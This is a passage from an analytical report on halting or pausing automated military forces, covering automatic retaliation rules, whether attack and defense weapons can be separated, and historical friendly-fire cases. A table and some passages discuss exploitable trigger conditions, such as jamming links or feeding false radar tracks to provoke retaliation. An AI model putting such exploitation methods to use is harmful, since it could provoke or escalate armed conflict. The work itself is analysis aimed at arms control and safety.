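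The calculation therefore has to include the mistaken launches Perimeter prevents as well as those it causes. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that leaders under pressure would launch on a false warning. Perimeter reduces that to 0.02% but adds a 0.03% chance of its own false trigger. The total risk falls by half, so the system is worth having even if it deters no one abroad. Nobody knows whether the real numbers were close to these, and the argument works only for a government that would otherwise launch on warning.

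### A pause that ends when someone breaks it

A conventional force could follow a similar rule. Its weapons would hold fire during a pause but resume attacking automatically if the other side struck. An opponent could then no longer strike first during the pause without facing retaliation.

Conventional retaliation is less frightening than nuclear retaliation, so it has to be more certain. If an attacker would gain twice as much from sinking a destroyer as it would lose from the likely response, it holds back only when the chance of a response exceeds two in three. A hesitant captain might not make a response that likely. Automation therefore adds more to conventional deterrence than to nuclear deterrence, and a mistaken conventional strike, while terrible, is less likely to end in catastrophe than a mistaken nuclear one.

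However, the rule restarts the war after every attack, including attacks that a commander might have let pass. In the earlier illustration, a group with working defenses faced a 4% chance of attack during a pause. An attack killed 50 people, and renewed fighting killed 2,000. Suppose that commanders free to choose would resume the war after half of all attacks. Expected deaths are then 0.04 × (50 + 1,000), or 42. With automatic resumption, every attack leads to 2,050 deaths. If the rule cuts the chance of an attack to 2%, expected deaths are 0.02 × 2,050, or 41.

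The case for automatic retaliation depends almost entirely on how strongly the rule deters attacks. If the rule halves the chance of an attack, it saves one expected life, and a false-trigger rate of 0.05% per pause would cancel that gain. If it cuts the chance to 1%, it saves about 21 expected lives, and the false-trigger rate would have to reach roughly 1% per pause to cancel the gain.

Stray shots could easily push the rate of hits above the lower limit. Suppose each of the two naval groups has ten loitering munitions as well as its six missile boats, for 32 uncrewed machines in all. If each machine has a one-in-1,000 chance of attacking despite the pause, the chance that at least one does so is about 3%. If defenses stop three out of four such attacks, about 0.8% of pauses still end in a hit. That is 16 times the 0.05% limit, before counting any errors by the sensors that detect a hit.

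Requiring two attacks before the rule applies would make retaliation for a malfunction less likely. If the machines fail independently, the chance that two or more of the 32 attack is only about 0.05%. But machines running the same faulty software would probably fail together. An opponent who knew about the requirement could also attack once without triggering retaliation, and would presumably target the destroyer.

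| What triggers the resumed attack | What could trigger it by mistake | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| The command link goes dead | Bad weather or a broken radio | Jam the link to provoke an attack, then blame the other side for it |
| Radar shows an incoming missile | A false track or a stray drone | Feed the radar false tracks |
| The destroyer takes a hit | A missile fired before the pause, or a machine that never got the order | A third party that wants the war to continue fires one missile |
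| Two separate launchers attack within ten minutes | A fault shared by several machines | Take one free shot |
| The destroyer takes a hit, and a surviving officer then approves | The officer misreads the situation | Hunt for the surviving officers |

A lost link alone should never trigger automatic retaliation, because anyone with a cheap jammer could then start a war.

### Whether a secret rule can deter

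Keeping automatic retaliation secret removes its main benefit, because an opponent who doesn't know about the rule can't take it into account. In the example above, the chance of an attack would stay at 4%, and expected deaths would rise from 42 to 82.

Even so, the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Thompson found no evidence that senior officials in the Reagan administration knew about it, and the chief Soviet arms negotiator of the period said that nobody had told him either. The Soviets kept the secret partly because they feared the Americans would find a way to disable the system. Secrecy also did little to stop Perimeter from calming Soviet leaders, since they only had to know about it themselves. Similarly, a destroyer captain might be slower to fire at a doubtful radar track if the boats were sure to retaliate for a real attack.

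Publishing the exact trigger would let an opponent game it, as with a circuit breaker's threshold. A navy could announce that the rule exists and keep the details secret, as Britain does with its letters. But the opponent cannot inspect the software and may dismiss the announcement as a bluff, in which case the navy again bears the risk with little deterrence in return. (Signaling restraint is hard for similar reasons.)

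### The boats strike back

In the naval example, the pause order arrives after each group has fired two missiles at the other's destroyer. Suppose each group's missile boats are programmed to resume attacking if their destroyer is hit. About five and a half minutes later, one of the missiles hits a destroyer. The software on that destroyer's boats registers a hit during the pause and launches every strike missile they have. The other group's boats then do the same. The pause has collapsed because of missiles fired before it began, even though neither government broke its word.

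The designers could have the boats ignore hits for the first 11 minutes, as in the staggered full halt, but a new attack could then be mistaken for an old one. To tell the two apart reliably, the software would need a record of every launch, which a jammed or damaged group may not have.

Automatic resumption also gives an attacker a reason to strike harder. Disabling the destroyer may be enough to prevent retaliation if only its crew can order it, but if the boats will retaliate by themselves, the attacker has to hit all seven vessels at once. The rule may well prevent small attacks, but it makes any attack that still happens larger. The boats would respond by firing a salvo at a ship carrying a few hundred people, with no human deciding to fire. By any ordinary reading, that is a major military operation of the kind Bessent described.

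A navy can deal with the threat to its commanders in a less dangerous way. Before the pause, it can name officers in order of succession, some of them ashore or on distant ships, who may release the boats' missiles if everyone above them is dead or out of contact. It can also keep a few relay drones ready to carry a signed release order past the jamming, much as the American rockets would have done. An attacker who sank the destroyer would still have to expect retaliation, perhaps an hour later. The boats would follow the old bomber rule and keep their strike missiles locked until a valid order arrived.

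## Can attack and defense functions be separated?

A partial halt that locks a boat's strike missiles but leaves its interceptors live works only if someone can sort the missiles into attack and defense groups. If an interceptor can also sink a ship, the boat can still attack during the halt.

Whether a weapon's attack and defense functions can be separated can depend on whether we consider its hardware, its software mode or the intended effect of a shot. Hardware limits what the weapon can physically do. A gun with a range of 1.5 kilometers can't hit a ship 100 kilometers away, whatever its software. The software mode determines what the weapon is currently allowed to do. The intended effect is what a particular shot is meant to accomplish, and the same missile in the same mode can be used to save a crew or open a surprise attack. Hardware, mode and intent also take very different amounts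 of time to change. A US destroyer normally has to visit a port to swap the missiles in its launch tubes, while changing a mode takes seconds and a commander's intentions can change without anyone touching the machine.

### Jervis's four cases

The political scientist Robert Jervis asked a similar question about whole countries in 1978. He started from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbors less safe, so they arm too, even if none of them wants a war. He argued that the severity of this dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and on whether other states can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one.

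| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell the postures apart** | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and striking first pays | The dilemma remains, but states can often find levels of arms that suit everyone |
| **Others can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; an aggressor's purchases give warning | Safest: peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

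The two naval groups probably belong in the left column, because in the earlier example one group had 32 strike missiles and the other could engage only 20. Separating attack from defense would therefore move them from the most dangerous case to the one below it, which is still not the safest. Two peaceful commanders could keep their defenses on without frightening each other, but a commander who wanted a battle could still gain by starting it.

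Jervis did not expect every weapon to be clearly offensive or defensive. Delegates at disarmament talks between the world wars had spent much of their time trying to separate the two, and the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that the answer depends on which end of the weapon you are looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that there are clear cases on both sides even if the line is blurred. Jervis mostly agreed with Simon. He considered a weapon purely defensive if it could keep an enemy out but could not enter the enemy's land. Forts nearly meet this test, while short-range anti-aircraft missiles are ambiguous because they can advance with an army. He also mentioned Woodrow Wilson's idea of putting guns only at the back of merchant ships, so that the ships could not start a fight. Few modern weapons have hardware that separates attack from defense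 in this way.

The objection that weapons can't be classed as offensive or defensive later became standard. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, lists it with others, such as the claim that states misjudge which side has the advantage, and cites Jack Levy, John Mearsheimer and Colin Gray among the critics. He finds many of the criticisms unpersuasive, but thinks scholars should stop looking for a single balance between attack and defense because it can differ between regions and between pairs of states.

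That concession makes the problem easier to solve for a pause. Two naval groups need to know only which weapons could hurt the other group from their current positions, not how to label each weapon for every situation. A short-range rocket is harmless to a fleet 100 kilometers away but a serious threat to a garrison across a river. Some critics also report that the theory fails to predict wars and battles, but this has little bearing on what a given missile can hit.

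### An interceptor that sinks ships

The US Navy's SM-6 shoots down aircraft and missiles, and it can also attack ships. In January 2016 the destroyer John Paul Jones fired one at the Reuben James, a retired frigate, off Hawaii and reportedly sank it, according to CSIS's *Standard Missile-6 (SM-6)*. The same source quotes Ashton Carter, then the defense secretary, calling the missile "basically a twofer." Naval Sea Systems Command's *Navy successfully tests new SM-6 capability* (2016) describes the anti-ship role as a carryover from the older SM-2 interceptor. The Navy added it to the SM-6 through software upgrades, according to TWZ's *SM-6 Missile Used To Strike Frigate During Massive Sinking Exercise In Pacific*. In July 2025 the US Army sank a target at sea with an SM-6 fired from land in northern Australia (Page, 2025, *US Army Deploys, Fires Mid-Range Capability During Talisman Sabre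 25*).

The missile is better at defense than attack. Its warhead weighs 64 kilograms, against more than 200 for a dedicated anti-ship missile such as the Harpoon, and its designers meant it to burst near aircraft. CSIS cites an analyst who expects a hit to disable a large warship temporarily rather than sink it. Even so, a hit that wrecks the ship's radar would leave the crew in danger from any missiles that follow.

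How much this matters depends on how many such missiles a group carries. Suppose a group has 32 dedicated strike missiles and 40 interceptors, 10 of which can also hit ships. Before the halt, it can send 42 missiles at the other group. A partial halt leaves it only the 10 interceptors, and an opponent able to engage 20 missiles could probably stop them. Firing all 10 would leave the attacker with 30 interceptors, enough to engage 15 missiles in reply. But if all 40 interceptors could hit ships, the halt would cut the threat only from 72 missiles to 40, still twice what the opponent can engage.

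Software could partly separate attack from defense by preventing a destroyer from firing SM-6 missiles at surface targets. But explosive drone boats are surface targets too, and the destroyer would have to stop them with guns and shorter-range weapons. A navy worried about drone boats would want the restriction removed for defensive reasons.

### The launchers in Romania and Poland

The longest public argument over separating attack from defense concerned the Mk 41, a block of vertical tubes from which US warships fire both interceptors and Tomahawk land-attack cruise missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground launchers for missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers but did not cover ships. The United States later decided to put the Mk 41 on land as part of Aegis Ashore, a missile defense system. Before the first site opened, the Arms Control Association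 reported that it was not publicly known whether the land version would still be able to fire cruise missiles.

The two European sites, at Deveselu in Romania and Redzikowo in Poland, can each hold up to 24 SM-3 interceptors, according to CSIS's *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense*. Redzikowo is about 1,300 kilometers from Moscow, within the roughly 1,600-kilometer range of modern Tomahawks. In February 2019 Russia demanded that the United States destroy the launch system in Romania. The US mission to NATO replied that the United States was in "full compliance," RFE/RL reported.

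The INF Treaty ended on August 2, 2019. Sixteen days later, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on San Nicolas Island, California, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometers. According to Willett's *US tests ground-launched missile concept previously banned under INF*, a spokesperson confirmed the launcher type and told Janes that the system tested was not the same as Aegis Ashore. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* describes what looked like a shipboard launcher bolted to a semi-trailer.

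The test confirmed that a tube deep enough for an SM-6 also has room for a Tomahawk, as the missiles' dimensions had already largely shown. An SM-6 is 6.55 meters long with a booster 53 centimeters wide, and a Tomahawk with its booster is slightly shorter and about as wide. Any separation between attack and defense at the European sites therefore has to come from the equipment around the tubes. In 2017 the State Department said the sites lacked "the software, fire control hardware, support equipment, and other infrastructure" to launch Tomahawks. That may well have been true, but a government can add software and electronics later, and Russia had only an American promise that this would not happen.

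The treaty's own test didn't help much either. As the Federation of American Scientists reads it, a launcher violated the treaty only once it had fired a banned missile from the ground, which the Mk 41 never did while the treaty was in force. That standard is reasonable for a court, but a commander in a crisis needs to know what the launcher might do next. The federation also suspects that Vladimir Putin objected mainly to having any missile defenses in Europe, in which case no technical fix would have satisfied him.

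Even loading the tubes only with interceptors might not have kept the sites purely defensive. In 2015 Congress told the Pentagon to study air defenses for them, possibly by putting SM-2 or SM-6 missiles in some tubes, according to CSIS's *Aegis Ashore*. Redzikowo is about 180 kilometers from Baltiysk, the main base of Russia's Baltic Fleet, and CSIS gives the SM-6 a range of 370 kilometers. With the right software, SM-6s installed to protect the site from aircraft could have threatened ships across much of the southern Baltic.

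Poland has since asked to buy Tomahawks outright. Militarnyi's *Poland Seeks to Acquire American Tomahawk Cruise Missiles* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has recommended approval, that Congress could consider the sale in early 2027, and that Warsaw has not named a launcher. Aviation Week's *Poland Seeking Typhon System For Tomahawks* identifies the launcher as Typhon, the U.S. Army's truck-towed system. Typhon fires both Tomahawks and SM-6s, according to TWZ's *SM-6 Fired At Target Ship Down Under By U.S. Army’s Typhon Launcher* (2025). A pause order that listed launchers by type could not classify Typhon as either attack or defense, so it would have to distinguish between the missiles instead.

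### Air defenses on the attack

A weapon can also attack without leaving the role its designers gave it. In May 2023 Ukrainian forces shot down several Russian jets and helicopters over Russia's Bryansk region, and Ukrainian officials later credited a Patriot air-defense battery. The Patriot was shooting at aircraft, as it was designed to do, in what would ordinarily be called an ambush inside the enemy's country.

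Yet the shot may have been defensive in effect. Russian jets release glide bombs from tens of kilometers away, often while still over Russian-held land, and shooting down the jet is usually easier than shooting down every bomb. If a pause had allowed "defensive fire" without defining it, the Ukrainian and Russian commanders could have sincerely disagreed about whether the shot was a violation.

From 2022, Russian forces fired interceptors from the S-300, a long-range air defense system, at ground targets in Ukraine, including in the cities of Kharkiv and Mykolaiv. The missiles are inaccurate against ground targets, which near a city mostly shifts the danger from soldiers to civilians. A pause agreement that exempted weapons labeled "air defense" would not have protected either city from these attacks.

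Small drones have even less built-in separation between attack and defense. In 2024 Ukrainian crews began ramming Russian reconnaissance drones with the same kind of piloted drones they flew into vehicles, and purpose-built interceptor drones followed. These interceptors are small, fast aircraft with a camera and usually an explosive charge. Their short flight time and small charge limit the damage they can do, but an operator within range could steer one into a truck or a radar antenna. A software lock on target types could prevent that until someone removed the lock.

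Policy already restricts how some drones attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to engage. This policy governs who decides to attack, but one limiting what the drone may hit would be just as easy to impose and to lift.

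The Pentagon is also bringing attack and defense closer together in its purchasing. In July 2026, Hegseth created a single manager position for both offensive and defensive uncrewed systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). A single office has good reason to buy one airframe and one software package for both jobs, since shared parts are cheaper. If it does, it will be harder to halt future forces' attack functions while keeping their defenses running.

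### Radars, networks and models that do both jobs

Locking all strike missiles would leave the systems that aim them working. Brown, Gould and Hamilton's circuit breaker would keep target acquisition, the first step of a strike, running through a pause.

A pause that stops firing but not surveillance preserves each side's ability to strike first. Surveillance keeps the uncertainty about a ship's position near zero, so a group can fire accurately as soon as the pause ends. Without it, a ship moving at 15 meters per second could be anywhere within 9 kilometers of its last known position after ten minutes, an area of about 250 square kilometers. After an hour, the area is about 9,200 square kilometers.

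The earth's curvature partly separates attack from defense, because it limits what a ship's radar can detect at sea level. The destroyer's radar, which picks up a low-flying missile at 28 kilometers, can detect a ship 20 meters tall at about 37. With the two groups 100 kilometers apart, neither destroyer's radar can detect the other. The radar that guides point defense therefore contributes almost nothing to the strike list, which depends mainly on drones, aircraft, satellites and passive receivers that pick up radio signals. Two navies could agree to leave ship radars on and keep their drones on their own side.

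Without drones, neither group could check that the other had paused, and both would lose early warning and much of the reach of their best interceptors. The SM-6 carries its own radar seeker, so it can hit targets that the ship's sensors can't detect if another sensor on the network has found them. The drone that extends a destroyer's defenses past the horizon also provides targeting data for its attacks.

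AI models make attack and defense even harder to separate. A recognition model that distinguishes missiles from gulls may share most of its internal structure with one that distinguishes destroyers from ferries, and many designers would use a single model for both. A navy could block the "destroyer" output from reaching the strike launchers, but the model would still produce it and the computer could store it. Deleting ship tracks after a few minutes would help, but it would also erase evidence of who moved first. Data that a group gathers during a pause can also be used to train a better model for the next fight.

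Rules written for individual weapons don't address this problem. The Department of Defense's directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it covers a missile boat but not the surveillance drone that supplies the boat's targets. Just Security expects the definitions to become harder to apply, because the autonomy may come to lie in a network of linked machines. A rule for halts would be more useful if it governed the connections between machines, cutting the data path from shared sensors to strike launchers and leaving the path to interceptors open.

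### Jamming, counter-fire and reconnaissance drones

Some acts are hard to classify even when everyone agrees on what the machine did. The mode table for the two naval groups allowed jamming an incoming missile and blocked jamming the other group's command radios. Jamming satellite navigation falls between the two. It can defend a group by sending a loitering munition off course, but the signal also reaches everyone nearby. The other group's boats, or an uninvolved tanker, might lose their position and drift over an agreed line.

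US policy gives little guidance on separating attack from defense. The Department of Defense exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects rather than people. Because the exemption depends on the kind of force, it could cover both a jammer that protects a ship and one that clears the way for an attack.

Firing back at the launcher that fired is a strike, even though the motive may be self-defense, because it needs strike weapons and targeting data and does the same damage. Permission to fire back can also become outdated. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent after a particular formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives, leaving it unclear whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks. The same problem arises when a missile boat fires and then moves off among five identical boats. Ten minutes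 later, permission to hit "the boat that fired" has in effect become permission to hit any of them, because they can't be told apart.

An unarmed reconnaissance drone may still be guiding a weapon. On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the aircraft had entered its airspace, while the United States said it was over international waters. In response to the loss of this uncrewed aircraft, President Donald Trump approved strikes that could have killed people, then called them off.

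Shooting down a reconnaissance drone during a pause has another drawback, because the other side may be using it to check compliance. A group that shoots down every drone it sees may keep its position hidden but also convince its opponent that it is hiding something. Intercepting reconnaissance drones is defensible as self-protection when an attack is clearly coming, but it is a poor automatic default at any other time.

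Attack and defense are harder to separate when a force is moving, because its defended zone moves with it. A destroyer traveling at 15 meters per second would reach a drone hovering 900 meters ahead in one minute. Software that measures only relative motion would register the drone as approaching and might shoot it, although the drone never moved. A pause that keeps defenses on should therefore limit where ships may sail. Otherwise, a captain could clear a path through the other side's drones by sailing at them.

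### Three tests for a defensive shot

Since labeling weapons as attack or defense often fails, a designer could test each shot instead. The natural tests are whether the target is inbound, how far away it is, and whose territory it is over.

For the first, let **r** be the target's position relative to the ship and **v** its relative velocity. If nobody changes course, the time to closest approach and the miss distance are

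*t* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|² and *d* = |**r** + **v***t*|.

A boat might treat a target as inbound if *t*, the time until its closest approach, is between 0 and 60 seconds and *d*, its distance from the boat at that point, is under 1 kilometer. A missile 15 kilometers away flying straight at the boat at 300 meters per second qualifies, with *t* = 50 seconds and *d* = 0. A patrol aircraft at the same distance, flying at 150 meters per second and 3 degrees off a direct course, would miss by about 0.8 kilometers. It would qualify 40 seconds later unless it turned away, because the test detects a course that harmless aircraft also fly. The test can also miss real attacks. A missile 20 kilometers away and 20 degrees off a direct course appears set to pass nearly 7 kilometers from the boat until it turns.

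Guarding a group of ships makes false alarms more likely than guarding one. An aircraft 20 kilometers from a single ship would pass within a kilometer of it on about 6 degrees of possible headings. With seven ships spread out at similar distances, up to 40 degrees of headings would bring the aircraft that close to at least one of them. If headings were random, the share of passing aircraft that looked inbound would rise from 1.6% to as much as 11%.

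A threat's distance is better measured in seconds from the ship than in kilometers. At 10 kilometers, a supersonic missile is 12 seconds away, a subsonic one 33 seconds and a slow drone more than four minutes. A limit of 60 seconds lets the ship respond to the supersonic missile as soon as its radar detects it and to the subsonic one from 18 kilometers, while the drone has to come within 2.4 kilometers. The ship loses about 30 seconds of warning against the subsonic missile but fires fewer mistaken shots. However, a jet with glide bombs, or a drone relaying the ship's position, may do its damage without ever coming within a minute of the ship.

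Territory is the simplest test of whether a shot is defensive on land, but it is often useless at sea, where national waters end 12 nautical miles from the coast. Two opposing naval groups could instead draw a line halfway between them and count a shot as defensive only if the target has crossed it. If the groups are 100 kilometers apart, a missile crossing the line is still 50 kilometers from its target, well beyond the range at which a ship's radar can detect it, so the rule would not restrict point defense. The rule fails if the groups drift into each other, or if the target is a bomber that can attack without crossing the line.

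Requiring a target to pass all three tests would prevent many mistaken shots, but it would also cause the weapon to miss more real attacks than any one test would alone. If each test wrongly rejects 2% of real attacks, independently of the others, the combination rejects nearly 6%, so the weapon would not respond to about one missile in a salvo of 20.

### What can stay on

The judgments below assume two groups about 100 kilometers apart. Attack and defense would be harder to separate for forces a few kilometers apart on land, where even a gun meant for shooting down drones can reach the other side.

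| Function | Separation from attack | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging and decoys | Good | They damage nothing |
| Point-defense guns | Good | They can't reach the other group |
| Jamming a missile's homing radar | Good | The target is already on its way, and the jamming lasts seconds |
| The ship's own radar | Fairly good | It can't see ships over the horizon |
| Long-range interceptors | Poor if they can also hit ships | Only software prevents an attack |
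| Surveillance drones and shared networks | Poor | The same data aims interceptors and strike missiles |
| AI recognition models | Poor | One model can supply both kinds of target |
| Jamming radios or satellite navigation | Poor | The effects spread well beyond the attacker |
| Counter-fire at launchers | None | It is a strike |

Attack and defense can be separated well in functions that act close to the defended ship, but not in those that act close to the opponent. Unfortunately, the defenses that are easiest to separate from attack are also the weakest. A ship that can use interceptors from the moment a subsonic missile comes over the horizon has about 90 seconds to respond and may get several shots. A ship limited to its guns can fire only during the missile's last 1.5 kilometers, which takes five seconds. A navy that wants both a convincing pause and a protected crew should therefore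 buy medium-range interceptors that can't attack distant ships, even though they will be less useful in a war than missiles like the SM-6.

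## How safe are automatic defenses left running?

An interceptor that can't reach the other group's ships can still destroy a patrol plane or an airliner that comes too close. American crews have made that mistake several times, and one crew was hit by missiles while its last defense was on standby. A crew trying to avoid one of these errors can easily make the other.

### A gun on standby

On May 17, 1987, the frigate USS Stark was in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, in which the United States was neutral. Her crew was tracking an Iraqi F-1 fighter and noticed at 9:07 p.m. that it had changed course, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. They called for the captain but could not find him. At 9:08 they radioed the pilot to ask who he was, as he was firing his second Exocet anti-ship missile. At about that time they put the ship's Phalanx, an automatic gun for last-second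 defense, into "standby mode," in which it does not fire. A lookout reported an incoming missile at 9:09, but nobody told the officer directing the ship's weapons. The two Exocets killed 37 sailors and wounded 21, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Stark (FFG-31)*.

No halt was in force, yet the crew did not get from standby to firing in the roughly two minutes they had. Even an automatic gun might not have saved the ship, because frigates of this class carry the Phalanx near the stern, where the superstructure blocks part of its view forward.

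### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The Army's Patriot batteries made the opposite mistake twice in under two weeks. A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard. That 1970s system was designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, crews were told not to use the automatic mode. They began using it in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement.

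In 2003 the Patriot batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, found that they engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that they almost certainly destroyed eight and probably the ninth. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

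The first friendly aircraft shot down under that self-defense rule was a British Tornado returning from Iraq. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, as it began its descent toward a base in Kuwait, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer because its IFF had a fault its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen.

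The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), concluded that the battery's crew had followed the rules of engagement. It partly blamed software criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when Iraq had only some of them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

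Commanders then ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Hawley writes that they wanted a "second look" before anything fired, but the batteries' computers stayed in automatic mode. On April 2, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that crews should prepare. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired at the track, destroying a Navy F/A-18 and killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had named Patriot missiles as one of his main worries in his last email home.

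The official account differs on one point. According to a press report preserved by the AI Incident Database, investigators found that the operators believed they were tracking a real missile and that the command center ordered the launch of two interceptors. The accident would then be simply a misidentification. Hawley's version is more specific about the equipment, and he led the Army's later work on operator vigilance. Both accounts could be partly true, since an officer can believe a missile is real and still not intend to fire yet.

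### Coming back from a halt

If Hawley is right, those ten or so days of standby are the closest thing on record to a trial of partly halted automatic defenses, and the defenses failed when someone lifted the halt. A battery could fire only if the computer had chosen a target and a launcher was ready. Commanders had kept the launchers from being ready, but the computer could still choose targets. A battery in that state looks halted but can fire after a single order, and everyone who might give that order has to remember this.

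Timing adds to the risk. Crews usually take weapons off standby because they have seen something alarming, so they tend to reactivate them when a suspicious track is already on the screen. If that track is false, no safeguard remains to catch the error.

The remedy for the missile boats in the naval example is to ensure that powering up a launcher never authorizes it to fire. Weapons leaving a halt should return in a mode that requires approval for each shot, whatever mode they were in before. The software should also discard its old tracks and detect targets again, since false tracks may not reappear. If that takes ten seconds, a subsonic missile gets 3 kilometers closer, which usually still leaves the crew time to respond, but a supersonic missile covers 8.5 of the 28 kilometers between the horizon and the ship.

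This is also an argument against standby as a compromise. The Stark's gun was on standby and never fired. The Patriot launchers fired as soon as they came off standby. A navy might do better to leave a short-range gun fully on, under narrow rules, and properly lock its longer-range interceptors.

### Errors at sea

While fighting Iranian gunboats on July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported it descending toward them. The captain was very likely thinking about the attack on the Stark, which had happened just over a year earlier.

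In February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri responded to an Iraqi missile attack by launching chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The frigate USS Jarrett's Phalanx gun, which was in automatic mode, fired at the chaff, and a few rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody died. In a halted group of seven vessels, all free to use decoys, one vessel's decoys could likewise set off another's gun.

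Humans made the decisions throughout the US Navy's best-documented recent case of friendly fire. Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 interceptors at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One hit a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed a plane length or two behind a second jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. They had mistaken the aircraft for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

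Much of the equipment meant to prevent this was not working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours. The IFF equipment was failing, and the sailors on watch didn't know. The Gettysburg had also reduced her radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The Navy later found the IFF problem on other ships and has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Still, investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent," as Task & Purpose reported. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy put much of the blame on poor integration between the cruiser and the rest of the group.

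Stopping the defenses took far too long. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that after someone said "Stop shooting at us" over a radio circuit, the watch officer did not order a hold on fire for almost five minutes. The second jet was about a minute behind the first. A partial halt that leaves defenses running therefore needs a second, faster halt that stops defensive fire too. A navy could build it so that any report of a mistaken shot immediately blocks fire at everything except objects seconds from impact.

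The war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026 has added more cases. On the night of March 1, friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses," which suggests ground-based missiles. But Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) attributes all three to a piloted Kuwaiti F/A-18. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, called that account uncorroborated as of June. By early October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed four F-15Es destroyed in the war, so the enemy had shot down at most one.

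On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military calls "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. The pilot survived. Pitas and Lang (2026) report in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* that Iran had just launched drones and missiles at shipping and American forces. The military is still investigating, and Slayton (2026) writes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet.

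No public information so far suggests that an automatic weapon was responsible for either incident, so they are weak evidence of how often machines err. They are useful as a comparison because trained people with modern equipment keep making the same mistake. The F-16 loss also came during something somewhat like a partial pause. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reported that the United States had not renewed large-scale operations, but it was blockading Iranian ports and defending ships against frequent attacks.

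### Why a pause makes false alarms worse

Even a very accurate defense will mostly raise false alarms if nearly everything it sees is harmless. Let *F* be the number of harmless flights for each real missile, *e* the chance that the defense mistakes a given flight for a missile, and *s* the chance that it recognizes a real missile. The share of alarms that are real is

*s* / (*s* + *Fe*).

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles in Iraq in 2003, a ratio it gave as 4,000 to 1. At that ratio (*F* = 4,000), a defense that mistakes 0.1% of friendly flights for threats makes four wrong identifications for every real threat, so only one alarm in five is real even if it never misses a missile.

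Patriot did much better than that. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. Nine of its 11 engagements were therefore correct, which sounds fairly good, but that share would fall if the other side stopped launching missiles. The table compares the month of fighting in 2003 with two hypothetical months of pause, in which half as many aircraft fly and the other side launches one missile or none.

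| Month | Harmless flights | Real missiles | Wrong alarms at 0.1% | Wrong alarms at the 2003 rate | Share of alarms that are real (0.1% / 2003 rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 41 | 2 | 18% / 82% |
| Pause, one violation | 20,500 | 1 | 20.5 | 1 | 5% / 50% |
| Pause, no violation | 20,500 | 0 | 20.5 | 1 | 0% / 0% |

The equipment is equally accurate in every row. During a pause that both sides respect, every alarm is false, so an operator who learned in combat to trust the system will be wrong each time they believe an alarm.

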